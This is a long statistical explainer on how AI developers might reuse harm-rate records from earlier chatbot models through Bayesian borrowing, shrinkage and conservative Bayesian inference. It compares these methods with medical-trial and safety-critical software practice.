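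The discount factor is limited because it combines every kind of difference into one number, a₀. Huang and colleagues point out that a₀ covers both changes in the mix of people and changes in how outcomes arise, although the two call for different remedies. So the developer should correct for the differences it can measure, such as the share of teenagers, before choosing a discount for the rest.

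## Can the new system's first data decide how much to borrow?

A developer that fixes its discount before the pilot has to guess how much the new model has changed the harm rate, but the pilot provides some evidence about that. At the old chatbot's rate of 20 per 100,000, a pilot of 20,000 turns would produce about four harmful replies. The old record looks relevant if the pilot produces four, but not if it produces 15. *Dynamic borrowing* methods set the discount according to how well the old and new data agree. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the successor has the same mix of users as the old chatbot, so only the model changes.

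### Test first, then pool

The simplest method is *test-then-pool*. The developer tests whether the two harm rates differ. If the difference is statistically significant, the developer uses only the pilot data. Otherwise, the developer combines the two datasets.

Suppose the developer tests for an increase at the 5% level. With eight harmful replies in the pilot, the *p*-value is 0.06, so it pools the data and estimates 21 per 100,000. With nine, the *p*-value is 0.03, so it drops the old record and estimates 45 (own arithmetic). One extra harmful reply more than doubles the estimate, which is hard to defend.

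The method also treats a failure to find a difference as evidence of no difference, and small pilots often fail to find differences. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, give an example in which 12 of 40 adults responded to treatment in one trial and 40 children were then enrolled in another. Even with a lenient 20% significance level for the first test, the analyst would pool the data if anywhere from 7 to 18 children responded.

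### Letting the drift variance be unknown

A *commensurate prior* replaces the yes-or-no test with a gradual discount. It centres the new log harm rate on the old one and gives the unknown drift variance τ² its own prior. If the pilot agrees with the old record, small values of τ become more plausible and the old record counts for more.

In a simplified version, suppose τ is either 0.1 (harm rates barely change) or 1 (they often change by a factor of 2.7), and the developer considers these equally likely. The probability that τ is 1 falls to 32% after four harmful replies in the pilot, but rises to 59% after eight and 98% after twelve. The corresponding estimates of the harm rate are about 20, 31 and 55 per 100,000 (own arithmetic, treating log rates as normally distributed). An apparent doubling, from four harmful replies to eight, therefore hardly changes the developer's opinion about drift,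 and the result depends mostly on the initial 50:50 split.

This is unavoidable with one predecessor and one pilot, because together they provide only one observation of a change. Developers with a longer history can do better.

### Learning from several earlier models

To build a *meta-analytic-predictive prior*, the analyst treats the recorded rates of several earlier systems as exchangeable draws from one population, estimates the population's average and spread, and uses them to predict the next draw. That prediction becomes the prior for the new system. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *From priors to performance* that this has a practical advantage for regulators, because the analyst can write down the whole prior before seeing any of the new data.

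OpenAI's published rates for its four Thinking models show what such a prior might look like. Self-harm rates ranged from 3.7 to 5.6 per 100,000, which gives a 95% prediction interval of about 2.5 to 10 for a fifth model. Hate rates ranged from 11.4 to 39.0, which gives an interval of about 3 to 200 (own arithmetic, ignoring sampling noise). The hate interval is so wide partly because four models give a poor estimate of how much hate rates vary between models. Analysts usually narrow such intervals by adding a prior for the spread. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues use one that makes values of τ above 2 unlikely and call it a common choice.

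The method still fails if the new model doesn't follow the pattern of its predecessors. Huang and colleagues recount that Schmidli and colleagues proposed a *robust* version in 2014, which mixes the prediction with a vague prior. If the pilot conflicts with the prediction, the vague prior dominates.

### The robust mixture on a pilot of 20,000 turns

The running example has only one old record, so that record supplies the informative part of the mixture. Suppose the developer gives it a weight of 0.8, meaning an 80% probability that the old record applies to the new model in full. The other 0.2 goes to a vague prior that carries only as much information as one harmful reply in 5,000 turns. This prior has the same average as the old record, 20 per 100,000, but allows almost any plausible rate.

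Each part predicts how many harmful replies the pilot will contain. For a prior worth *a* events in *b* turns (a gamma distribution), the probability of *k* events in *n* new turns is:

P(k) = [Γ(a + k) / (Γ(a) × k!)] × (b / (b + n))^a × (n / (b + n))^k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Bayes' theorem then gives the new weight on the old record:

new weight = 0.8 × P_old(k) / [0.8 × P_old(k) + 0.2 × P_vague(k)]

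The part that predicted the pilot better gains weight. The developer adds the pilot's events and turns to the prior's within each part, then takes the weighted average of the two results as the overall estimate (own arithmetic).

| Harmful replies in pilot | Pilot's own rate | P_old | P_vague | Weight on old record | Estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 18.9% | 8.2% | 0.90 | 20 |
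| 8 | 40 | 3.2% | 3.4% | 0.79 | 24 |
| 12 | 60 | 0.09% | 1.4% | 0.22 | 46 |

The mixture gives sensible results in the first and last rows. The developer relies on the old record when the pilot matches it, and mostly abandons it when the pilot shows three times the old rate.

The middle row should worry a safety team because the pilot shows a harm rate twice the old one, and the method removes about four-fifths of the increase. Eight harmful replies were about equally likely under both parts, so the weight stays close to where the developer set it. The single figure of 24 also leaves out the split in the result, with a 79% chance that the rate is near 21 and a 21% chance that it is somewhere around 36. The probability that the rate exceeds 30 is about 14% (own arithmetic), and a developer should report that probability alongside the estimate.

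Whether this shrinkage is a mistake depends on how often harm rates double. The next table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of three methods over many hypothetical pilots. The fixed discount counts the old record as 3 events in 15,000 turns, roughly what a τ of 0.55 implies (own arithmetic).

| True rate of new model | Pilot alone | Fixed discount | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
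| 20 (unchanged) | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 (doubled) | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| 60 (tripled) | 17 | 20 | 23 |

The mixture is excellent if the harm rate hasn't changed, but it does worse than the pilot alone if the rate has doubled or tripled. It assumes that the rate either has not changed at all or could now be almost anything. OpenAI's rates mostly changed by an amount between these extremes, with a median factor of 1.5.

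A better mixture would discount the old record for drift before mixing it with the vague prior. If the informative part is 3 events in 15,000 turns, the estimates for four, eight and twelve harmful replies become 20, 32 and 45 (own arithmetic). The developer then reacts to a doubling much sooner and can still fall back on the vague prior if the new model behaves very differently from the old one.

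Making the vague prior even vaguer as a precaution, say a tenth of an event in 500 turns, raises the weight on the undiscounted old record from 0.79 to 0.93 after eight harmful replies and from 0.22 to 0.40 after twelve (own arithmetic). A vaguer prior spreads its predictions over more possible counts, so it gives each one a lower probability and more often predicts the observed count less well than the old record does.

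### How large must a pilot be?

Dynamic borrowing can respond only to changes that the pilot can reveal. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a doubling from 20 to 40 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. The pilot would need about 45,000 turns. At the old rate, these would contain nine harmful replies on average, and the developer would raise the alarm at 15 or more (own arithmetic, treating turns as independent and the old rate as known exactly).

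With 20,000 turns, the alarm would go off at nine or more harmful replies. It would catch a true tripling of the rate 84% of the time, but a true doubling only 41% of the time. The pilot would need roughly 150,000 turns to catch a 50% increase, which is about the median size of change in OpenAI's data (own arithmetic). Detection depends on the expected number of harmful replies, so for a harm with an old rate of 5 per 100,000, every pilot would have to be four times as large.

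These figures are lower limits, because turns are not fully independent and the old rate is not known exactly. They also make the starting weight more important than it might seem, since at most realistic pilot sizes a moderate increase in the rate will not produce enough conflict to override it.

### Updating the weight during a staged release

A developer doesn't have to stop collecting data after the pilot. If it releases the chatbot to a small share of users and then widens access in stages, it can update the weight after each one. The rule is:

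new odds on the old record = previous odds × P_old(new count) / P_vague(new count)

The developer updates each part of the mixture with data from the earlier stages, then calculates the probability of the new data under each part. After eight harmful replies in the pilot, the odds favour the old record by 0.79 to 0.21, or about 3.8. Suppose the next 20,000 turns contain eight more. The probability of this is 3.9% under the updated old record and 9.9% under the updated vague prior, so the odds fall to about 1.5 and the old record's weight falls to 0.60. If the rate stays at 40 per 100,000 turns, the estimate approaches it slowly (own arithmetic).

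| Turns so far | Harmful replies | Weight on old record | Estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 0.79 | 24 |
| 40,000 | 16 | 0.60 | 29 |
| 60,000 | 24 | 0.38 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 32 | 0.21 | 36 |

Updating in stages gives the same answer as analysing all 80,000 turns at once. But a developer that widened access because of the first estimate would have exposed many more people before the estimate passed 30. It makes sense to decide in advance what result will pause the release, and to base that rule on the probability that the rate is too high, because the average responds late.

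In its 2026 draft on Bayesian methods, the FDA asks sponsors (the companies running the trials) to set success criteria for every decision point in trials with interim decisions. It also warns that early analyses depend more on the prior because they have less data. Unlike most trials, a staged release may start with users, such as enthusiasts or employees, who differ from later ones. A rising harm rate could then reflect the change in users instead of the model. In that case, the developer should update the weight given to earlier evidence within each user group, or reweight the data from each stage to a common mix of users.

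### Shrinking many harm categories at once

Most developers track many kinds of harm, and drift is easier to judge from all of them together than from any one. If most categories have stayed near their old rates, a moderate jump in one is more likely to be chance. If the changes vary widely across categories, the old rates are a less reliable guide to the new system.

Willard James and Charles Stein turned this idea into a formula in 1961. It needs at least three categories whose measurements have the same known sampling variance, σ². The analyst moves every measurement part of the way towards a fixed point, here the category's old value:

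estimate = old value + [1 − (p − 2) × σ² / S] × (pilot value − old value)

Here *p* is the number of categories and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between pilot and old values. If the bracket is negative, analysts set it to zero. For normally distributed measurements, James and Stein proved that the formula gives a smaller total squared error, on average, than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. Even badly chosen old values don't raise this average error above that of the raw measurements, because *S* becomes large and the formula barely changes the measurements.

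Counts of harmful replies have unequal variances, but their square roots all have a variance of about ¼. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer tracks eight categories and would expect nine harmful replies in each at the old rates. The pilot contains 4, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10, 12 and 20. The squared differences between the square roots of the observed and expected counts add up to 3.84, so the bracket is 1 − 6 × 0.25 / 3.84, or 0.61. The estimate for the category with four harmful replies rises to 5.7, and the estimates for those with 12 and 20 fall to 10.8 and 15.2 (own arithmetic).

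The last of these is a problem for safety work, because the formula removes nearly half of an increase that is almost certainly real. At the old rate, twenty or more harmful replies in that category would occur by chance about once in 900 pilots. The formula still shrinks the increase because it applies one bracket to every category. James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error, so a developer can reduce the total while badly underestimating the one category that matters. In OpenAI's move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, the rate for hate more than tripled while the rate for self-harm hardly changed, so no common bracket would have suited both.

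One safeguard is to cap how far shrinkage can move any single estimate, for instance at half a standard deviation. The estimate for the category with a count of twenty would then fall only to about 17.8 (own arithmetic). Shrinkage is useful for ranking categories and planning where to look next, but when a single category crosses a limit, the response should be based on its own count.

The FDA's draft describes a slightly different form of the same method, in which the estimate for each group of patients combines that group's own result with the overall result. One example is a diabetes trial of the drug liraglutide that compared four regions of the world. Rates for different harm categories differ by a factor of ten or more, so it would make little sense to shrink their estimates towards the overall rate, and the old rates are a better target.

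### Why borrowing doesn't raise power for free

Dynamic borrowing uses the old record when it agrees with the pilot and drops it when it doesn't. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that, in most of the standard situations, this cannot give the developer more power without also leading to more false claims.

Their argument starts from the fact that the old data are fixed by the time the new data arrive, so any borrowing method amounts to a list of the new results that would lead to approval. For many common problems, including testing whether a single rate is above or below a limit, statisticians know the best list for any given false positive rate. This list, called the *uniformly most powerful* test, uses only the new data. A borrowing method with the same false positive rate can at best match it.

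Suppose the developer will release its chatbot only if the pilot shows that the harm rate is below 40 per 100,000. A false positive here means releasing a model whose true rate is 40. The table compares four rules for a pilot of 20,000 turns (own arithmetic). Under the mixture rules, which use the robust mixture with the undiscounted old record, the developer releases the model if the probability that the rate is below 40 is high enough.

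| Rule | Release if harmful replies number | Chance of release if true rate is 20 | Chance of release if true rate is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone, false positives at most 5% | 3 or fewer | 43% | 4% |
| Mixture, at least 95% probability | 7 or fewer | 95% | 45% |
| Pilot alone, same cut-off | 7 or fewer | 95% | 45% |
| Mixture, at least 99.8% probability | 3 or fewer | 43% | 4% |

The developer could have raised the chance of releasing a good model from 43% to 95% without any old data, by tolerating seven harmful replies instead of three. This is the same improvement that borrowing seems to give. If the developer tightens the mixture's threshold until false positives are rare again, it ends up with the original rule.

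Kopp-Schneider and colleagues found the same pattern in the children's trial. Without borrowing, 13 of the 40 children had to respond before the analyst could claim that the treatment beat a 20% response rate. Borrowing from the adults lowered this to 11 or 12, depending on the method, and restoring the false positive rate raised it back to 13 every time. They also built a deliberately absurd method that borrows only when the children's and adults' response rates match exactly. With a larger adult trial and the false positive rate controlled, 12 responders counted as a success under this method and 13 as a failure.

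*Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) recommends measuring a new borrowing method's false positive rate, then setting the test without borrowing to that same rate before comparing power. Without this step, a paper's claimed gain in power may come entirely from allowing more false positives.

The proof doesn't cover every case. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) deals with trials that test one drug in several diseases at once, where no single statistical test is best for every possible combination of results. An analyst can tune the borrowing to gain power for the combinations they care about most. A developer testing many harm categories is in a similar position. But most borrowing methods don't control false positives by themselves, and the paper suggests that a conventional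 multiple-testing procedure may be better where strict control is essential.

### The Bayesian reply

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that developers of treatments who want to borrow must give up strict control of false positives, and that doing so can be reasonable. A false positive rate describes what would happen if the new system's true rate were exactly at the limit. But the system has one true rate, and if the old record is a good guide to it, using that record leads to fewer wrong decisions.

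The FDA's draft takes a similar view. A Bayesian mainly wants to know how often approved products turn out to be ineffective, which depends on how common ineffective products are to begin with. The draft also advises against using the false positive rate to measure how strongly a prior influences a result. On this view, it is inconsistent to borrow evidence because it is relevant and then judge the analysis by assuming the evidence is wrong.

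Some researchers have accepted the trade openly. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis trials, defends the planned analysis of the Tigris trial, which uses an earlier trial to form a prior that favours the treatment. The paper acknowledges that the false positive rate will exceed the usual 5% if the treatment has no effect. It argues that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain from borrowing, so objecting to the false positive rate amounts to objecting to the prior.

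For the chatbot, the strength of this reply depends on how often successors get worse. In OpenAI's data, 6 of the 27 changes were increases by a factor of two or more. If one successor in five has a true rate of 40 and the rest stay at 20, about 11% of the models released under the mixture's 95% rule would have the doubled rate, compared with 2% under the strict rule. The mixture would still make fewer wrong decisions overall, 13% against 46%, because the strict rule holds back so many good models (own arithmetic).

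On these figures, the strict rule is better only if releasing a bad model does more than about five times as much harm as delaying a good one. That may not be true for mild harms, but it seems likely for self-harm content. A developer that dislikes both rules could instead run a pilot of 60,000 turns with no borrowing, and release 84% of the good models and only 3% of the bad ones (own arithmetic). Chatbot developers can usually collect more turns within days, whereas a researcher studying a rare childhood disease may never find more patients. The argument for tolerating false positives is therefore weaker in AI than in the medical settings where it was developed, except for harms so rare that no pilot is large enough.

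As a compromise, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, allow the false positive rate to rise by an amount that depends on how much the old and new data conflict. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, doubt that this makes much practical difference. They argue that if an analyst worries an assumption is false, it may be better to include that uncertainty in the model of the data. For a chatbot, that would mean giving drift a realistic variance, the same change that improved the robust mixture.

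### What the newer methods repair

The recent methods mostly address specific faults in the older ones. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2026) lists three problems with the robust mixture: analysts struggle to justify the vague prior, the starting weight doesn't limit how much they end up borrowing, and the vague part never quite equals an analysis of the new data alone. The second problem appears in the running example, where the weight on the old record rose from 0.80 to 0.90 when the pilot agreed with it.

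In their version, the pilot alone serves as the fallback, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a vague prior. The analyst measures how much the pilot overlaps with the old record and divides this by the largest overlap that any pilot could have produced. The starting odds are then multiplied by this ratio, which can't exceed 1, so the weight can fall but never rise. With a starting weight of 0.8, four, eight and twelve harmful replies would give weights of 0.80, 0.57 and 0.06, and estimates of 20, 29 and 58 (own arithmetic, using log rates). This version reacts faster to an increase than the robust mixture does.

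The starting weight also becomes easier to interpret. For common types of data, it limits the fraction of the old record's information that can enter the analysis. A weight of 0.8 lets in up to 48 of the old chatbot's 60 events (own arithmetic). This limit is useful to report to a regulator, and it shows that 0.8 is far too high for a record that is worth only three or four events because of drift.

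The *latent exchangeability prior*, which Chen and colleagues review, avoids discounting a whole dataset by one number. It infers which group each old record belongs to, and only one group shares the new system's parameters. This could suit a deployment in which the system prompt changed halfway through and only the later turns are relevant. But 299,940 of the old chatbot's 300,000 turns were harmless, and a harmless turn gives almost no evidence of which group it belongs to. If the developer knows when the prompt changed, splitting the record at that point would probably work better.

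*Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing* (Golchi and Morita, 2026) also gives each old record its own discount, but bases it on how well the person's characteristics fit the new population. Golchi and Morita warn that weighting alone may fail when the old dataset is much larger than the new one, because many small weights can still have a large total. At an average weight of 0.1, the old chatbot's turns would count as 30,000 turns, more than the whole pilot (own arithmetic). They therefore discard the worst-fitting records until the remaining weights add up to no more than the size of the new study.

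In the running example, that rule would cap the old record at 20,000 turns, or about four harmful replies at the old rate. This is close to what drift justifies, but only by coincidence. With a pilot of 100,000 turns, the same rule would allow 20 harmful replies from the old record, although the new model would be no more similar to the old one. Like other forms of reweighting, the method also can't correct for a change of model.

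Huang and colleagues try to handle both kinds of change together. They train a neural network on simulated pairs of old and new studies that differ in the people studied, in the outcomes for the same people, or in both. Given a real pair, the network estimates the new study's result in about 8 milliseconds. In the harder simulations with changed outcomes, the network's bias was as little as a fifth of the best older method's, and its false positive rate stayed close to the intended level.

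The network is reliable only for the kinds of change that its training simulations covered. An AI developer would therefore have to simulate realistic changes between models, and there is still very little public data on such changes. When Huang and colleagues applied the network to two groups of people at risk of dementia, it recovered the later group's risk level but, they report, did not make the estimate more precise. This fits the earlier proof that a good method mostly stops borrowing when the outcome has changed.

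### What drug regulators ask of those who borrow

Regulators have let companies borrow data from earlier studies in approvals. The FDA's draft describes a late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, whose main analysis included data from an earlier trial. The agency approved it in 2022. The FDA also accepted adult data as relevant to trials of two diabetes drugs in children, after its reviewers concluded that the disease works similarly in both groups even though it progresses differently.

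ICH E11A, a guideline from an international council that harmonises drug rules, covers this kind of extrapolation from adults to children. The FDA issued it in December 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, companies may do smaller studies in children once they have established that the disease and the response to treatment are similar to those in adults. The FDA's draft adds the drug's pharmacology to the comparison and calls for a justification drawn from a specific extrapolation plan. The company therefore has to argue for similarity before it borrows. The EU's rules on similarly safe AI models work the same way, although known biology gives a medical company a firmer basis for its case.

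The FDA's draft is not binding, and the FDA's page still marks it as not for implementation. But its recommendations are the most detailed public checklist for borrowing, and most are easy to adapt to AI systems.

| What the draft asks for | What a chatbot developer could do |
|---|---|
| A strong case for borrowing, including why the company can't manage without it | Explain why a larger pilot is not feasible |
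| All relevant evidence, including unfavourable evidence, and reasons for leaving any out | Include every comparable predecessor, not only the safest |
| A method fixed in advance | Record the starting weight and τ before grading the pilot |
| Simulations in which old and new data conflict | Test the method on harm rates that have doubled or tripled |
| The prior's influence, expressed as an equivalent number of patients, for all plausible results | Report effective events for each possible pilot count |
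| Results under other degrees of borrowing | Publish the estimate with no borrowing alongside the main one |

According to the draft, companies often choose dynamic methods because they borrow less when data conflict, which tends to reduce bias and mean squared error. The draft also cautions that these methods require more choices, such as how quickly borrowing should decline. The robust mixture's poor result when the rate doubled shows why the simulations matter. A developer that simulated only an unchanged rate and a tenfold increase would have thought the method nearly perfect.

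Some statisticians have reservations about the new guidance. In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland worries that priors will let researchers steer results towards the outcome they want. An AI company could do this as much by choosing a mixture's starting weight as by choosing a fixed discount factor. After eight harmful replies in the pilot, a starting weight of 0.8 gives an estimate of 24 per 100,000, and a weight of 0.2 gives 33 (own arithmetic).

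The draft's examples of borrowing mostly concern whether a treatment works. The FDA asks companies that use borrowed data to show that they will still collect enough new data to judge safety. An AI developer that borrows to claim a low harm rate is using old evidence to judge safety, where the FDA still wants new data.

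## What does a clean record show about rare, severe harm?

Borrowing evidence from earlier models or other deployments is most tempting when a harm is too rare to measure, such as giving someone usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. No affordable pilot would contain enough of these replies to estimate their rate, so the old record can seem to be the only evidence. But a pilot is also least able to show whether the old record still applies to the new system when the harm is this rare.

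Suppose the old chatbot gave no reply of this kind in 300,000 turns, and the pilot contains none in 20,000. If the new model's true rate is 1 in 1,000,000 turns, the pilot will be clean 98% of the time. If the rate is ten times as high, it will still be clean 82% of the time, and if it is fifty times as high, 37% of the time (own arithmetic). The pilot can therefore match the old chatbot's clean record even if the new model gives such replies much more often.

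Dynamic borrowing doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a robust mixture starts with a weight of 0.8 on the old record, and its vague prior is worth half an event in 5,000 turns. The clean pilot raises the weight on the old record to 0.90 (own arithmetic, using Jeffreys' prior for the old record). The developer would rely more on the old record because of a test the new model would probably have passed anyway.

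Kaur compares a clean result with a single failure as evidence about whether a harm rate is some given value or half that value. The clean result is stronger evidence when the harm is common, because a failure was expected, and the single failure is stronger when the harm is rare. In a pilot of 20,000 turns, the two are equally strong at a rate of about 3.5 per 100,000 (own calculation from Kaur's formula). The most severe harms should be far rarer than that, so a clean pilot would hardly change estimates of how often they occur.

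### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

When the data contain no events, the result of a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete prior. Software reliability researchers, including Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and Zhao, developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this problem. The analyst states only a few defensible beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence any of those priors gives.

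In the simplest case, the developer wants to claim that the old chatbot's rate of severe harm is at most 1 in 100,000 turns. Its only prior belief is 70% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000. Imagine a critic who accepts this belief but arranges the probabilities to make the claim look as weak as possible:

- The critic puts the whole 70% at exactly 1 in 1,000,000. At any lower rate, a clean record would be more likely, so it would support the claim more.
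- The critic puts the other 30% just above 1 in 100,000. Any lower rate would satisfy the claim, and a clean record would count more strongly against any higher one.

Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the rate it refers to, *p* for the claimed limit and *n* for the number of clean turns. Bayes' theorem then gives:

guaranteed confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The probability of 300,000 clean turns is 0.741 at the lower rate and 0.050 at the higher one. The guaranteed confidence is therefore 97%, calculated as 0.7 × 0.741 / (0.7 × 0.741 + 0.3 × 0.050) (own arithmetic). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that no prior consistent with the belief gives a lower confidence. The calculation treats turns as independent, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software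 Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds without that assumption.

How much a clean record shows depends heavily on the assessor's prior belief. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a driverless car would need to drive without a fatality to give 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. A conventional analysis requires 275 million. An assessor who is initially 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, but one who is initially 10% confident needs 476 million. In the chatbot example, lowering the prior confidence from 70% to 30% reduces the guarantee from 97% to 86%, and lowering it to 10% reduces the guarantee to 62% (own arithmetic).

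For a car, such a belief might come from a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional methods, or from the record of similar systems. A chatbot developer would find it much harder to justify 70%. Conventional software may contain no faults, so some confidence in perfection can be reasonable. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so even a reply it almost never gives remains possible.

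The method also has two consequences that may seem harsh. First, it can't support a claim stricter than the original belief. Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000 stays at 70% after any number of clean turns, because the critic can put the other 30% just above that rate. Second, a single failure removes almost all of the guaranteed confidence. If the old record contained one severe reply, and nobody could rule out a true rate as low as 1 in a billion, the guaranteed confidence would fall from 97% to below 1% (own arithmetic). The critic would put the 70% at 1 in a billion, where a failure is extremely unlikely, so after the failure almost all of the probability would shift to the higher rates covered by the other 30%.

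Few people would hold that prior. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this useful because an absurd worst case can show assessors that they have left out something they believe. A developer with good reason to think that no current model is that close to perfect could add this belief and get a higher guarantee.

### Passing the guarantee to a successor

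Suppose a new model replaces the old one, and the developer is 90% confident that it is no worse. Multiplying the two confidences seems natural and gives 0.9 × 0.972, or 87%. On this reasoning, the guarantee can never exceed 90%, however long the old record becomes.

However, the multiplication is valid only if the chance that the new model is no worse does not depend on how good the old one was. Without that assumption, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues proved for successors gives only 79%. The critic now divides the probability into three parts:

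- 60% on both models having a rate of 1 in 1,000,000
- 30% on both having a rate just above 1 in 100,000
- 10% on the old model being almost perfect and the new one having a rate just above 1 in 100,000

The last part causes the trouble because an almost perfect old model would very likely produce a clean record, so a longer clean record makes this scenario more probable. The table shows the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, before the new model has any data of its own (own arithmetic).

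| Clean turns by old model | Old model | New model, if "no worse" is independent of the old model's quality | New model, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 77% | 72% |
| 300,000 | 97% | 87% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 69% |
| 3,000,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 23% |

The last column peaks at about 330,000 turns, then falls. If the old model is extremely safe, a successor has more room to be worse, so confidence that the successor is no worse should perhaps fall.

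The right column depends on why the developer expects the new system to be no worse. According to Salako and colleagues, the independence assumption suits a system that has had known defects removed or a safety monitor added. Adding a filter to an unchanged chatbot might therefore justify 87%. They treat a replacement built from scratch by a better process differently, because it can still be worse than the old system if the old one was an unusually good product of the older process. A newly trained language model is more like that replacement, so 79% seems more defensible.

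Even 90% confidence that the new model is no worse than the old one is generous, since harm rates rose in 14 of the 27 model changes in the ChatGPT data from Williams and colleagues. At 50% confidence, the guarantee after 300,000 clean turns is 49% with the independence assumption and 22% without it. A developer could instead claim that the new model is at most three times as bad, which was true of 23 of the 27 changes. But the old model's rate would then have to be at most a third of the limit, and the guarantee with independence would be about 70% (own arithmetic), no higher than the developer's confidence in the old model before it had any record. Rare, severe harms may also change more or less than the common ones in those data.

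*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) showed that using the old model's probability distribution as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new one is certain to be no worse. For example, suppose the old model has a 70% chance of a harm rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and a 30% chance of 1 in 10,000. With that prior for the new model, 100,000 clean turns would give over 99.9% confidence that its rate is at most 1 in 100,000. But suppose the new model's bad case has improved from 1 in 10,000 to just above 1 in 100,000. The new model is then never worse than the old one, yet the same test gives only 85% confidence, because the remaining problem is harder to detect (own arithmetic).

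### Software that is "proven in use"

Engineers have long faced the same question when reusing software that has worked well elsewhere. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the earlier record. They suggest this may be too strict, because small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically and the old record is still relevant, though less so. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, also allows arguments from past operation, known as "proven-in-use" arguments.

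Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, note that neither these rules nor the FDA's test of substantial equivalence specifies how much weight to give a belief that a system is "no worse" alongside new evidence. In practice, assessors tend to make the same all-or-nothing choice as under the AI rules. A developer that applied IEC 61508's conditions literally would have to discard the record of every earlier language model, and also the current model's record if many more teenagers started using it.

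The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows why the conditions for transferring safety evidence are so strict. In June 1996, flight 501 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The official inquiry board traced the failure to software carried over from Ariane 4, where the same code had worked well. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could hold only small values. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large for the format. The main and backup units ran the same software, and both shut down.

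In the other case, the hardware around the software had changed. Between 1985 and 1987, Therac-25 radiotherapy machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the manufacturer had reused software from earlier machines. One of these, the Therac-20, had independent hardware interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was in an unsafe state, whereas the Therac-25 relied much more on software. The Therac-20 had at least one of the same software faults, but its interlocks had prevented overdoses, so its good record was evidence about the software and interlocks together.

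A chatbot's clean record can mislead in the same way. If a filter blocked every dangerous request before it reached the old model, 300,000 clean turns show little about how the model would have replied to those requests. A developer that reuses the model without the filter, or with a weaker one, is in much the same position as the manufacturer of the Therac-25. The developer could check how the model responds by replaying the blocked requests without the filter in a controlled setting.

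Regulators disagree about what to require when a failure must be too rare to test for. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that aviation rules set a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No practical test could show this before certification, so for design faults, Western aviation regulators ask for proof that the manufacturer followed good development practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice and for independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach seems the better model for AI, where good development practice is less settled than in aviation.

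### From one city to the next

Driverless-car developers have the same problem when they move a car with a safe record to a new city or replace its software. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in its first city without a fatality, which is enough to be 95% confident that it is as safe as human drivers there. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million fatality-free miles there to reach 95% confidence again, or about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% confident.

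So with 80% confidence, the second city requires more driving than the first did, even though the car now has a good record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the first assessment started from a strong direct belief in the car's safety, which the second replaces with the weaker belief that one city is no worse than the other. They think it may be unwise to discard the old evidence, but they recommend comparing the results with and without it.

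Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a more recent example, in which the same car moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Dangerous conditions make up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer, and the researchers use this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse. With 200 clean summer situations, the guaranteed confidence that the car fails in at most one situation in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it only to 89.9%, and the researchers estimate that these count for about as much as 120 clean summer ones.

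The paper omits the proof, and the second figure looks too high. A prior that fits all the beliefs stated in the paper gives only about 85% with the winter record included (own arithmetic). If so, the winter record is even weaker evidence than the paper reports. A chatbot developer would also struggle to produce a comparison as simple as 14% against 9%, because the situations in which a language model is dangerous are much harder to list in advance.

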